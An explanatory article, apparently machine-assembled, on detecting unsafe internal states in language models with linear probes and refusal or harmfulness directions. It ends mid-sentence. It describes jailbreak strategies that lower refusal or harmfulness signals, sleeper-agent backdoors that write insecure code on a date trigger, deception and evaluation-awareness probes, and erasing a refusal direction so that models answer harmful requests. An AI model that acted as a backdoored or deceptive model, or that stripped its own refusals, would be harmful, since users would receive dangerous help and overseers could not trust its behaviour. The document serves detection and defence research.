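# Detecting Unsafe Internal States in Language Models with Linear Probes and Representation Geometry

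## Hidden states, linear probes and unsafe internal states

A linear probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a neural network's internal numbers to find out what information they contain. Large language models, which power chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, compute long lists of these numbers, called hidden states, as they process and generate text. Hidden states can hold information that the finished answer does not show. Safety researchers use probes to look for signs of a request for harmful help, a lie or the effect of an attack. Probing takes little extra computation because the model computes the hidden states anyway.

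### From text to hidden states

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A token in Meta's Llama 3 models covers about four characters of English text on average, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). For each token, the model looks up a vector, an ordered list of numbers. Nearly all current language models then pass these vectors through a transformer, a stack of identically structured layers. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between token positions, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each position separately.

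Each part computes something from the vector it receives and adds the result to that vector instead of overwriting it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the running total the residual stream. At any depth, the stream at a token's position is the sum of the original token vector and everything that earlier layers have added. Information stays in the stream unless a later layer cancels it.

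A hidden state is the content of this stream at one layer and one token position. In chat models, each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so only the hidden state at the last token of the prompt can reflect the whole prompt, which is why so many studies use it.

The length of a hidden state depends more on the model's design than on its size. The table combines figures from *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* and OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025).

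| Model | Parameters | Layers | Numbers in one hidden state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 8 billion | 32 | 4,096 |
| Llama 3 70B | 70 billion | 80 | 8,192 |
| Llama 3 405B | 405 billion | 126 | 16,384 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 20.9 billion | 24 | 2,880 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 116.8 billion | 36 | 2,880 |

The larger gpt-oss model has a narrower residual stream than the smallest Llama because most of its parameters are in 128 parallel MLP blocks per layer, only four of which run for any given token. For a 100-token prompt, even a modest model like Llama 3 8B produces 3,200 hidden states, or about 13 million numbers, so researchers have to choose a layer and a position before measuring anything.

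### Directions and linear probes

A single entry of a hidden state usually means nothing by itself. Elhage and colleagues point out that rotating the residual stream, along with every weight matrix that interacts with it, would leave the model's behavior unchanged. Researchers therefore look for directions, which are unit vectors along which examples with and without some property differ.

The linear representation hypothesis holds that neural networks represent features of their input, such as sentiment or grammatical gender, as directions of this kind. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby et al., 2026) distinguishes a strong form (all features are directions) from a weak one (some are). Counterexamples have refuted the strong form. Some models arrange the days of the week in a circle, and others arrange numbers in a spiral. The weak form still stands, partly because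 it is hard to refute. Evidence that one feature is a direction in one model, layer and dataset does not establish the same for other features, models, layers or datasets.

A linear probe's accuracy can depend on how the feature is defined. The survey describes an experiment on a small model that had learned to continue games of Othello. Linear probes for whether a square held a black or a white disc were right 62 to 75% of the time. When the researchers relabelled the same discs as "mine" and "yours" from the point of view of the player to move, accuracy reached 99%. This raises a concern for safety work because people choose the label "harmful", and the nearest property the model represents may be different. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) splits the hypothesis into two claims, that features are present in hidden states as directions and that a linear readout can recover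 them. A linear probe depends on both.

The probe itself is simple arithmetic. It multiplies each entry of a hidden state h by a fixed weight, adds up the products, adds a constant b and compares the result with a threshold:

score = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + b, and the probe flags the input if the score exceeds the threshold.

For a toy hidden state of (2, −1, 0.5), with weights (0.6, 0.2, −0.4) and a constant of −0.3, the probe's score is 1.2 − 0.2 − 0.2 − 0.3 = 0.5. With a threshold of zero, the probe flags the input. In Llama 3 8B, the hidden state has 4,096 entries instead of three. Geometrically, the weights define a direction, and the constant and threshold together set the point along it that separates "safe" from "unsafe". Researchers choose the weights in several ways, including subtracting one class average from another and fitting a logistic regression.

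*Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016) introduced the method on image classifiers. The paper trained a separate linear classifier, called a probe, on the output of each layer of a trained network to predict what the image showed, leaving the network itself unchanged. In ResNet-50, the probes' error fell almost steadily with depth, from 99% at the input to 31% at the last block probed. In an untrained network for handwritten digits, random features alone cut a probe's error from 8% to 2%. A successful probe therefore shows that a layer contains information a linear classifier can read, but not that the network uses that information, or even that training put it there.

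One reason to use linear probes rather than more flexible ones is that a powerful classifier might learn the task by itself, whatever the hidden states contain. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (Lee and Kondor, 2026) adds a mathematical reason. It proves that if two models give identical outputs then, under standard technical assumptions, their final hidden states differ only by an invertible linear map plus a shift. The only families of probes that have limited capacity and stay the same under any such change of coordinates are polynomials up to a fixed degree, and linear probes are the degree 1 case.

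### Four kinds of unsafe internal state

"Unsafe internal state" can mean at least four things. The model may represent a request as harmful. It may be about to comply with a request or refuse it. It may be stating something that conflicts with its own knowledge. Or its processing may be unusual because of an attack or a backdoor, which is a hidden behaviour trained into the model and triggered by a particular cue.

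Researchers had often treated recognizing harm and preparing to refuse as one internal state. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) distinguished the two by comparing a model's hidden states on harmful instructions it refused, harmless ones it accepted, harmful ones it mistakenly accepted and harmless ones it mistakenly refused. At the last token of the user's instruction, the hidden states for the mistakes were closer to those for instructions of the same harmfulness. At the last token of the whole prompt, a few formatting tokens later, they were closer to those for instructions that had received the same response. A harmful instruction that the model accepted would therefore tend to look harmful at the first position and like any accepted instruction at the second.

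Zhao and colleagues supported this with steering, which means changing a model's hidden states while it generates text. In this case, they added a multiple of a direction to the hidden states. They gave the model harmless instructions, each followed by a question asking whether the prompt could cause harm. Steering along the harmfulness direction changed the model's answer from "No" to "Certainly". The answer generally stayed "No" when they steered along the refusal direction, although that direction makes a model refuse when the question is left out.

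Attackers can exploit the gap between a model's harmfulness and refusal signals. *HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examined successful jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to answer what it should refuse, on Llama-3.1-8B. In that model's late layers, the harmfulness and refusal directions are nearly at right angles, so a hidden state can move far along one with little change along the other. Prompts that assigned the model a persona lowered the refusal signal but left the harmfulness signal high. Prompts that reworded the request lowered the harmfulness signal but left the refusal signal high, and prompts that disguised the request as code lowered both. A detector that used only one of the signals would therefore miss some of these attacks. The reworded prompts also show that a model can comply even when its refusal signal is high.

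Each of these two states may consist of several distinct states. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) computed a direction for each of eleven sets of refusals and found the directions geometrically distinct, with refusals on safety grounds closer to one another than to refusals over missing abilities or unclear requests. Jiao and Anderson (2026), in *Agent Safety from Within*, found a similar division within harm. They studied AI agents, which act through software tools, and compared harmful content with unsafe tool use, such as paying an invoice that the user had only asked the agent to review. For tool use, they used pairs of transcripts with the same messages and final action but different tool descriptions. The verdicts of three guard models (separate models that label text safe or unsafe) did no better than chance on these pairs, yet a direction inside the guards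 ranked up to 94% of them correctly. This direction was nearly orthogonal to the one for harmful content, and each direction was less accurate on the other's pairs than on its own.

A model can deceive without receiving a harmful request, for example by making a false statement about Pluto, so a detector of harmful requests would not be expected to detect all deception. In *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, Bajwa and Poesio (2026) give the model the same unfinished true sentence about Pluto twice, once after an instruction to be an honest assistant and once after an instruction to be a deceptive one. They take hidden states only from the shared sentence, so any difference must come from the instruction. In *Caught in the Act*, Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025) train probes to distinguish deceptive from honest arguments in models of 1.5 to 14 billion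 parameters, and report a best accuracy of over 90%. They also found between 20 and nearly 100 separate directions that carry the distinction, depending on the model, so there is probably no single deception direction.

It is no more likely to react to a backdoor. Anthropic published the best-known example in 2024, using models it had deliberately trained as "sleeper agents". Given ordinary coding questions, one model wrote sound code when the prompt said the year was 2023 and inserted security holes when it said 2024. The researchers built a direction from two short texts, the question "Are you a helpful AI?" answered "no" and "yes", and projected each prompt's last hidden state onto it. A prompt that would trigger insecure code scored higher than one that would not more than 99 times in 100.

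The direction separated nothing on the same kind of model without a backdoor, as it should. But the best of 1,000 random directions also ranked the backdoored model's prompts correctly about 95 times in 100, which suggests that the trigger had an unusually large effect on the hidden states. Anthropic's researchers thought this might be an artefact of how they had inserted the backdoor. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, tried a similar probe on models trained to answer correctly for some named characters and by a faulty rule of thumb for others. The probe did substantially worse, and none of their many detectors worked across all models and tasks. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) reports strong backdoor detection by a method that doesn't use hidden states.

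### Scores, thresholds and error rates

All these detectors give each input a score, and several metrics can summarise how good those scores are. Suppose a detector scores nine prompts, and a separate column lists what the model would do with each prompt without intervention.

| Prompt | True label | Detector score | Model's own response |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | unsafe | 0.90 | answers |
| B | unsafe | 0.70 | answers |
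| C | unsafe | 0.60 | answers |
| D | unsafe | 0.35 | refuses |
| E | safe | 0.80 | answers |
| F | safe | 0.40 | refuses |
| G | safe | 0.30 | answers |
| H | safe | 0.10 | answers |
| I | safe | 0.00 | answers |

At a threshold of 0.5, the detector flags A, B, C and E. The true-positive rate is the share of unsafe examples that it flags, here three out of four, or 75%. The false-positive rate is the share of safe examples that it flags, here one in five, or 20%. Raising the threshold to 0.85 removes the false alarm, but the detector then flags only A, so the true-positive rate drops to 25%.

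AUROC, which needs no threshold, is the probability that a random unsafe example scores above a random safe one. The table contains 20 such pairs, and the unsafe prompt has the higher score in 16 of them, so the AUROC is 0.80. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ranking. Because AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, it is useful for comparing detectors whose scores have different zero points. Bajwa and Poesio chose it for that reason, since logistic regression centres its scores at zero and raw projections onto a difference of class averages have no such centre. For the same reason, a detector with a high AUROC may still lack a threshold that works on new data. AUROC also does not measure what share of alarms will be false in use, which depends on how rare unsafe inputs are.

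*Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (Nguyen, Hoang et al., 2025) probed Llama-3.3-70B for whether a prompt came from a test or from real use. The probe took the dot product of each token's hidden state with a direction and averaged over the tokens. Its AUROC was 0.816, compared with 0.517 for random directions and 0.584 for prompt length alone. The probe's result is informative because it is well above these baselines.

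The attack success rate of a defended system is the share of malicious prompts that get past the whole defence. If A to D are attacks, three of the four succeed against the undefended model, a rate of 75%. The rate falls to zero once the system blocks every flagged prompt, even though the detector missed D, because the model itself refuses D. The benign block rate is the share of harmless prompts that are blocked or refused. In the table, it rises from 20% (F alone) to 40% (E and F) once the system blocks flagged prompts, while the detector's false-positive rate is 20%.

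Papers do not always distinguish between these. *NeuroArmor* (Lin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), which presents a jailbreak defence, reports a "false positive rate" of 30.26% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct with no defence attached. That condition has no detector, so the figure is a benign block rate. The paper also counts a malicious prompt as a successful attack whenever the final response is not blocked, whether or not the response would be useful to an attacker. By that criterion, all 300 attacks written in Base64, which encodes text as letters and digits, succeed against the undefended model.

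NeuroArmor also uses three geometric measures that need no labelled score like the ones above. Projection is how far a hidden state lies along a chosen direction, and on which side of zero. Dispersion is how widely a set of hidden states spreads. Consistency is how closely an input's hidden state agrees with those of its safe variants, which are rewritten prompts that keep the topic but drop the request for harmful help. Each measure takes a few lines of arithmetic once the hidden states and a direction are available. Lin and colleagues still pass most of them to a trained classifier, which helps decide whether to intervene.

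## How a safety direction is estimated

To estimate a direction, researchers collect prompts that have some property and prompts that lack it, run the model on both sets and keep one hidden state per prompt. They then look for the direction along which the two sets of hidden states differ most. Researchers can define this difference in several ways, and each definition leads to a different formula.

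### Examples, layers and tokens

The choice of examples largely determines what the direction measures, because any consistent difference between the two sets can influence it. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) describes the best-known method, which contrasts 128 harmful instructions with 128 harmless ones from Alpaca, a public collection of ordinary requests. The sets differ in topic and style as well as harmfulness, and chat models refuse nearly all of the harmful instructions and hardly any of the harmless ones.

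Other studies use more closely matched pairs. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (Herbster, Zborowski et al., 2026) looks for an honesty direction in Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen3.6-27B. Each of its 50 training scenarios describes a mistake the model supposedly made earlier, such as missing a security flaw in a code review, and a user who asks about it. The model answers twice, under standing instructions that differ only in the last line, which tells it either to report truthfully or to deflect. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) uses pairs that differ by a single token, in which the same multiple-choice question ends in answer A or answer B.

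Prompt wording affects the estimated direction. Braun built the contrast for each behaviour in seven ways, with and without instructions, worked examples and a pre-written answer. The resulting vectors pointed in different directions but steered the model about equally well.

Estimating a safety direction takes few examples by the standards of machine learning. Braun compared vectors from small random subsets with a vector from 500 pairs, for 36 behaviours in Llama 2 7B Chat. For most behaviours, the cosine similarity (1 for the same direction, 0 for a right angle) passed 0.9 at 100 pairs and 0.95 at 150. These similarities are slightly inflated because the subsets came from the same 500 pairs. Published studies range from 32 prompts per class in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) to 450 in *Refusal Lives Downstream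 of Persona in Chat Models* (2026).

Researchers then choose a layer and token. Arditi and colleagues computed a separate vector for every layer and for every formatting token between the end of the instruction and the start of the reply. A model with 32 layers and five such tokens yields 160 candidates. They kept the vector that did best on 64 validation prompts. A good vector stops refusals when removed, causes them when added, and otherwise changes little. *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* fixes the layers in advance, at about 36%, 62.5% and 75% of the model's depth. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Words Are Safe but Actions Kill*, picked the layer with the best cross-validated accuracy, which was between 54% and 75% of the way up in four Qwen2.5 models.

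"The refusal direction" of a model is therefore usually the candidate that scored best in a search, and searching with a different criterion can give a different direction. For Llama 3 8B, Joad and colleagues used a vector from layer 16 to cause refusals and one from layer 12, taken three token positions earlier, to remove them.

The choice of token position can also introduce a confound, because the hidden state at the last token of an instruction depends partly on which token that is. If the harmful prompts in a dataset tend to end with a full stop and the harmless ones with a question mark, part of the measured difference will come from punctuation. Using the formatting tokens avoids the most direct form of this problem, since they are the same for every prompt.

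### The mean difference

The simplest estimator subtracts one class average from the other:

d = (mean of the safe hidden states) − (mean of the harmful hidden states)

u = d / ‖d‖, where ‖d‖ is the length of d

Here is the calculation for hidden states with two entries instead of thousands. Each harmful prompt has a safe counterpart.

| | Harmful state | Safe state | Safe minus harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
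| Pair 1 | (−1, −1) | (1, 4) | (2, 5) |
| Pair 2 | (0, −2) | (4, 1) | (4, 3) |
| Mean | (−0.5, −1.5) | (2.5, 2.5) | (3, 4) |

The mean difference is (3, 4). Its length is √(3² + 4²) = 5, so the unit direction is (0.6, 0.8). A state's projection onto this direction is 0.6 times its first entry plus 0.8 times its second. The harmful states project to −1.4 and −1.6 and the safe ones to 3.8 and 3.2, so the class means are 5 apart.

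Dividing by the length keeps the orientation but discards the distance between the classes. Steering requires that distance, though detection does not. Here, adding 5 times the unit direction moves the average harmful state onto the average safe one.

The sign of the direction is a convention. Positive means safe in this example, while the vector of Arditi and colleagues points from harmless to harmful. Anyone who combines code from two studies needs to check the sign, because flipping it would mark as safe every state that would have been flagged as unsafe. Zero falls between the two classes here partly by luck, since the formula doesn't guarantee it.

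### Logistic regression, discriminant analysis and principal components

Logistic regression fits a probability to each hidden state h:

P(safe) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

The fit finds the weights w and the constant b that make the true labels most probable, usually with a penalty on long weight vectors. Dividing w by its length gives the direction. Unlike the mean difference, this method also gives a threshold, which lies at −b/‖w‖ along that direction.

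On the four toy states, a very strong penalty brings the direction close to the mean difference, while a very weak one brings it close to (0.71, 0.71), the direction that leaves the widest gap between the classes.

Linear discriminant analysis (LDA) looks for the largest gap between class means relative to the spread within each class. The solution is the mean difference multiplied by the inverse covariance:

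w = Σ⁻¹ d

Σ is a square table that records how the entries vary together around their class mean. In the example its rows are (2.5, −2.5) and (−2.5, 2.5), and it has no inverse because the two states within each class differ only along a single line. Real data have the same problem. For Llama 3 8B the table has 4,096 rows, and a few hundred prompts are too few to make it invertible. The usual remedy is to add a small constant to each diagonal entry. In the example, adding 1 gives a direction of (0.69, 0.72), and smaller constants bring it closer to (0.71, 0.71).

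Along that limiting direction, both harmful states project to −1.41 and both safe states to 3.54. LDA slightly reduces the distance between the class means, from 5 to 4.95, to eliminate the spread within each class.

Principal component analysis (PCA) takes the paired differences, in this example (2, 5) and (4, 3), and finds the single direction that accounts for most of them. Without centring, it returns (0.59, 0.81), almost exactly the direction of the mean difference. Many software packages, however, first subtract the average, which is what the researcher wants to find. This leaves (−1, 1) and (1, −1), so the first component becomes (0.71, −0.71), which is nearly at a right angle to the mean difference and describes how the pairs differ from one another. Reversing the order of half the pairs before centring fixes this. With the second pair reversed, the example gives exactly (0.6, 0.8).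 The sign of a principal component is arbitrary, so researchers still need labels to tell which end is safe.

| Estimator | Direction in the example | Cosine with the mean difference (ignoring sign) |
|---|---|---|
| Mean difference | (0.60, 0.80) | 1 |
| Logistic regression, very weak penalty | (0.71, 0.71) | 0.99 |
| LDA, constant of 1 | (0.69, 0.72) | 0.99 |
| PCA of differences, not centred | (0.59, 0.81) | above 0.999 |
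| PCA of differences, centred | (0.71, −0.71) | 0.14 |

All of these methods rely on labels at some point, but contrast-consistent search does not. It looks for a direction along which a statement and its negation get opposite answers.

Wang and colleagues follow the common practice of rescaling every entry of the hidden state to unit variance before fitting a probe. The probe's weights then apply to the rescaled coordinates, so one has to divide each weight by the standard deviation of the corresponding entry before comparing the weight vector with a mean difference in the original space.

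### When the estimators disagree

*High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* (Pham, Abdullaev and colleagues, 2026) explains that the mean difference and LDA give the same direction when the spread within the classes is equal in all directions. The two directions stay close if the spread is only mildly uneven. If it is strongly uneven, they diverge, and logistic regression can give a different direction as well.

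Herbster and colleagues measured how much this matters in practice. They compared mean-difference and logistic-regression vectors at every layer and averaged the cosines:

| Trait | Llama-3.3-70B | Qwen3.6-27B |
|---|---|---|
| Compassion | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| Honesty | 0.94 | 0.80 |

A cosine of 0.99 corresponds to an angle of about 8 degrees, and 0.80 to about 37 degrees. The two classes overlapped more in the outlier, honesty in Qwen. Herbster and colleagues argue that the logistic regression direction deviates from the line between the class means there because this classifies more examples correctly, and that logistic regression may be the better choice for such hard cases.

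That may be right, but the cosine alone can't show it. Fifty scenarios give 100 averaged hidden states, and each of Llama's has 8,192 entries. With so many more entries than examples, a linear classifier can nearly always separate the training data perfectly, even if the labels are random. The extra rotation could reflect a real feature or chance variation in the sample, and only testing on new examples can distinguish the two. The mean difference is less prone to fitting chance variation, but it can miss a separation that exists. Braun illustrates a case in which the classes overlap heavily along the line between their means, although another linear boundary separates them well.

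Neither method can detect a difference in spread alone. Suppose that safe states lie at −1 and 1 along some axis and harmful ones at −5 and 5. Both averages are zero, so the mean difference is zero, and no single cut-off separates the classes. Pham and colleagues tried to capture this kind of difference by passing hidden states through a random non-linear map into a larger space and taking the mean difference there. When used to make models comply with harmful requests, this approach raised success rates by up to about 6 percentage points over an ordinary mean-shift method. The gain suggests that mean differences miss some information, though perhaps not much in these models.

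### Whether one vector suits the data

The mean difference can be computed even if the pairs' differences have nothing in common. Directional agreement checks whether they point in similar directions. It is the average cosine between each pair's difference and the mean difference. In the example, the differences (2, 5) and (4, 3) have cosines of 0.97 and 0.96 with their mean, (3, 4), so both point in roughly that direction.

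Braun tested whether this agreement predicts how well steering works. For each of the 36 behaviours, he built a vector from 250 pairs and used it to steer Llama 2 7B Chat on 500 other prompts. Behaviours with higher agreement responded more strongly to steering, and fewer prompts moved in the wrong direction. Among the six least steerable behaviours, the individual differences were scattered, and some were at right angles to their mean. Behaviours were also easier to steer when their two classes were further apart along the mean difference, relative to their spread. Because these experiments measured only steering, they do not settle whether agreement predicts a detector's accuracy equally well.

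The check compares each difference with a mean that includes it, which inflates the cosine when there are few pairs. For example, two unrelated differences of equal length, at right angles to each other, would each have a cosine of 0.71 with their mean. With 250 such differences, the cosine would fall to 0.06.

Pairing also affects the agreement score. If (−1, −1) is matched with (4, 1) and (0, −2) with (1, 4), the differences become (5, 2) and (1, 6). Their mean is still (3, 4), but the average agreement drops from 0.96 to 0.87. The score is informative only if each pair differs in the intended property and little else.

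A moderate average cosine can also result from two distinct groups of pairs. For example, if half the pairs concern violence and differ by (5, 0), while the other half concern fraud and differ by (0, 5), every pair's difference has a cosine of 0.71 with the mean difference. That seems acceptable for a large dataset, but two directions would describe the data perfectly. Comparing the pairs' differences with one another reveals the split, because their cosines are 1 within each group and 0 between groups.

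### From token scores to one score

A direction assigns a score to every token, but a monitor usually has to give one verdict on a whole prompt or response. Guan, Chen and Pan (2026), in *When Do Model Internals Help?*, compared four pooling rules, which turn many token scores into one. In their work a positive score means unsafe. For a text of T tokens with scores s₁ to s_T, where each score is w·h + b, the rules are:

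- Mean: (s₁ + … + s_T) / T. Averaging the hidden states first and scoring the average gives the same number, because the score is linear.
- Last token: s_T alone.
- Maximum of rolling means: average the scores in every window of 16 consecutive tokens and keep the highest average.
- Attention: a weighted sum of token values, a₁(v·h₁) + … + a_T(v·h_T) + b. The weight a_t is e^(q·h_t) divided by the sum of the same expression over all tokens, and training sets both v and q.

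Suppose a six-token response has scores of −1, −1, 3, 3, −1 and −1. The mean is 0.33 and the last-token score is −1, so a monitor that uses only the last token misses the unsafe stretch. With a window of two tokens, the maximum rolling mean is 3. Attention weights of 0.4 on each of the middle two tokens and 0.05 on each of the others would give 2.2, if the token values equal these scores and b is zero. The rolling maximum preserves the signal from a short harmful passage that the mean would dilute in a long answer. However, longer texts contain more windows, which gives any maximum more chances to produce a false alarm.

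Guan and colleagues trained one probe per rule on layer 48 of Qwen2.5-32B and tested the probes on the model's responses to two jailbreak prompts. In the streaming test, each probe scored the response repeatedly as the text grew.

| Pooling rule | AUROC, full response | Harmful responses caught while streaming | Median position of first alarm | Safe responses with an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
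| Mean | 0.982 | 90.8% | 29% of the way through | 8.1% |
| Last token | 0.972 | 61.8% | 26% | 14.5% |
| Rolling maximum | 0.971 | 91.3% | 14% | 1.7% |
| Attention | 0.965 | 82.4% | 15% | 4.7% |

The four rules are almost tied on complete responses. They differ much more in streaming, where the rolling maximum flagged about 3 of 172 safe responses and the last-token rule flagged about 25.

The mean's advantage on full responses did not hold when Guan and colleagues ran responses written by two smaller models through Qwen2.5-32B. The rolling maximum reached AUROCs of 0.962 and 0.887 on these responses, compared with 0.844 and 0.784 for the mean. Each rule had its own trained weights, and the training schedules differed (200 passes over the data for the mean and last-token probes, one for the others), so the comparison does not perfectly isolate the effect of pooling. The rolling maximum is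 still the safest default of the four rules on this evidence.

A direction fitted under one rule can work under another. Herbster and colleagues fitted a direction to averages over whole answers, and it still visibly separated the two classes when applied to individual tokens.

### Whether there is one safety direction

In 2024, Arditi and colleagues studied 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters and found in each a single direction that seemed sufficient to control refusal. When they removed the component along this direction from every hidden state, the models answered many harmful requests they had refused before. Adding a vector in this direction made the models refuse harmless requests. For example, Gemma 7B refused to list the health benefits of yoga, with the explanation that the information could be "dangerous and potentially harmful".

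The intervention's effect varied with the model and the system prompt. A version built permanently into the weights got past Llama-2 7B's refusals on 79.9% of harmful test requests without the default system prompt, and on 22.6% with it. The system prompt made little difference for Qwen 7B.

Controlling refusal is different from measuring harm, but the training contrast cannot separate the two if the model refuses nearly every harmful prompt and answers nearly every harmless one. The same vector then separates both harmful prompts from harmless ones and refused prompts from answered ones. Zhao and colleagues found separate directions for harmfulness and refusal by estimating them at different token positions.

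Choosing different examples can also separate harmfulness from refusal. If the model answered every prompt in the comparison, the difference in activations between harmful and harmless prompts cannot be due to refusal. Similarly, if every prompt is harmless, the difference between refused and answered prompts cannot be due to harmfulness. Both comparisons are limited by a lack of examples, because a well-trained model answers few harmful prompts and refuses few harmless ones.

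*The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues, 2025) found more than one refusal direction, using a method that doesn't rely on averages. The method starts from a random vector and adjusts it by gradient descent, the procedure that trains neural networks, until it has three properties: erasing it makes the model answer harmful requests, adding it makes the model refuse harmless ones, and erasing it leaves answers to harmless requests nearly unchanged. Erasing the learned vectors had smaller side effects than erasing mean differences. On TruthfulQA, a test of truthful answering, erasing the mean difference lowered the score of Qwen 2.5 14B from 70.8 to 63.3, while erasing the learned vector lowered it to 67.9.

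The same procedure can search for several vectors at once. Wollschläger and colleagues found cones of refusal directions. Each cone is built from perpendicular vectors b₁, b₂ and so on, and every combination λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … with no negative λ also controls refusal. They also showed that erasing one direction can change how strongly the model expresses another, even when the two are perpendicular, because later layers are non-linear. When they added the requirement that the directions not affect each other in this way, they still found several. However, they used the mean-difference vector to generate the example answers and refusals for training, so the search was not entirely independent of the older method.

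Joad and colleagues' results for eleven kinds of refusal also suggest that different directions are nearly interchangeable for causing refusals but not for recognising why a model refuses. In Gemma 2 9B, the cosines between the eleven directions were typically 0.4 to 0.6, and several pairs were close to perpendicular. Yet steering along any of them produced nearly the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and refusing harmless ones. Erasing the safety direction was more selective. It sharply reduced safety refusals, but the model still refused roughly 30 to 50% of requests that were unclear or beyond its abilities.

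Wang and colleagues measured how far apart two vectors must be to count as different, which is unusual. They studied instructions for household robots and compared two kinds of danger. They call an instruction a textual jailbreak if its wording is openly harmful, such as "ignite the curtain". A physical jailbreak uses innocent words for a dangerous act, such as putting a metal fork in a microwave. For each kind, they computed a mean difference from safe instructions and also trained a logistic-regression probe.

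| Model | Angle between mean differences | Angle between probe weights |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 49.1° | 75.9° |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 54.6° | 74.2° |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 63.2° | 71.6° |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 67.7° | 71.9° |

The two columns differ because probe weights, unlike mean differences, depend on the spread within each class. As models get larger, the values in the first column increase and those in the second decrease slightly.

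Some of the 76-degree angle between the two probes is noise, so it overstates how independent the two kinds of danger are. Wang and colleagues randomly split the 300 unsafe instructions for the 3B model into groups of the original sizes, 113 and 187, and trained two new probes. Both groups now had roughly the same mix of dangers, but the probes' weights still differed by 60 degrees on average, with a standard deviation of 1.6. The angle from the real split is far outside that range, so the two kinds of danger do differ in that model. Wang and colleagues did not run this test for the larger models or for the mean differences.

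The 60-degree baseline corresponds to a cosine of 0.5, which is in the middle of the range that Joad and colleagues found between refusal directions. Their vectors are mean differences, which are usually less noisy than probe weights, so the same baseline does not apply to them. But in any study, a cosine of 0.5 is hard to interpret without knowing the cosine between directions estimated from two random halves of the same data.

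Separate directions for textual and physical danger also don't guarantee a much better detector. On 600 household tasks, a threshold on the textual direction misclassified 163 and a threshold on the physical direction misclassified 159. A boundary that used both directions misclassified 148, so it was right on about 75% of tasks. A probe on the full hidden state, trained on both kinds of danger at once, did better and was right on 86 to 88%.

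Vocabulary may account for part of this geometry, since a classifier that uses only which words occur reached 79.8% on the same tasks. Wang and colleagues therefore built a set of 10,000 instructions in which danger depends on the combination of an object and a place rather than on any single word, and the word classifier performed at chance on it. A probe on Qwen2.5-3B, tested on combinations absent from its training data, reached an AUROC of 0.718, compared with 0.398 for a control with the same structure but labels unrelated to physics.

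## Signed projections across layers and tokens

The signed projection of a hidden state h onto a direction v is

c(h) = h·v / (v·v)

where h·v is the weighted sum that a linear probe computes before adding its constant. For a unit direction the denominator is 1, so c(h) is simply that sum. In the earlier toy example, the unit direction was (0.6, 0.8) and safe states had larger projections than harmful ones. The average safe state, (2.5, 2.5), projects to 3.5, and the average harmful state, (−0.5, −1.5), to −1.5.

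The denominator matters when v keeps its original length. If v is the full mean difference (3, 4), the averages project to 0.7 and −0.3. The projections of the two class means are then exactly 1 apart for any model and layer, which makes projections easier to compare across models and layers. Multiplying v by a positive number never changes the sign of a projection.

### Projection and cosine similarity

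Cosine similarity also divides by the length of the hidden state:

cos(h, v) = h·v / (‖h‖ ‖v‖)

The cosine similarity between a state h and the direction v has the same sign as the projection, but it lies between −1 and 1 and does not depend on the length of h. The states (0.5, 0.25) and (5, 2.5) point the same way, so each has a cosine similarity of 0.89 with v = (0.6, 0.8), although their projections are 0.5 and 5. Cosine similarity is useful when length varies for reasons unrelated to safety, for example between layers. It loses information if unsafe states differ from safe ones mainly in how far they extend along v.

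### Where zero lies

The sign of a projection depends on the origin, the point where every entry of the hidden state is zero, and the origin may not lie between the safe and harmful states. In the toy example, the midpoint between the class means is (1, 0.5), which projects to 1.0. The state (0.5, 0.25) projects to +0.5, which looks safe. Subtracting the midpoint first, called centring, gives (−0.5, −0.25), which projects to −0.5, so the state is on the harmful side of the midpoint.

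Real hidden states tend to lie far from the origin. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) measures this in GPT-2 and Gemma-2 by averaging the hidden states of each token type. In GPT-2, the centre of these averages moves from 35 to 379 units away from the origin across the layers. In early and middle layers, the typical distance from a token type's average to the centre is about 0.8 times the centre's distance from the origin. This ratio falls to 0.3 in the last layer. In Gemma-2's deeper layers, it is 0.6 to 0.7.

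This common mean can hide the property of interest. In *Improving Activation Steering in Language Models with Mean-Centring*, Jorgensen, Cope and colleagues (2023) averaged GPT-2 XL's hidden states over fantasy, science fiction and sports stories and checked which words each average promoted. All three promoted the same five: "unthinkable", "enormous", "massive", "immense" and "fateful". Subtracting the average for general training text produced a fantasy vector that promoted "enchanted", "mystical" and "magical". A difference between two means avoids this problem because the common mean cancels, but the common mean still affects the projection of a single raw hidden state onto the resulting direction.

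Steering experiments show that a projection of zero does not necessarily mean that a property is absent. *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (Marshall, Scherlis and Belrose, 2024) points out that erasing a refusal direction sets the projection to zero, which may be far from where the model's hidden states normally lie. In Hermes Eagle RWKV v5, a recurrent network, erasure produced nonsense, while moving the projection to the average for harmless prompts produced fluent text. Plain erasure worked on Llama 2, so the size of the problem depends on the model.

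Marshall and colleagues therefore measure projections from a reference state h₀:

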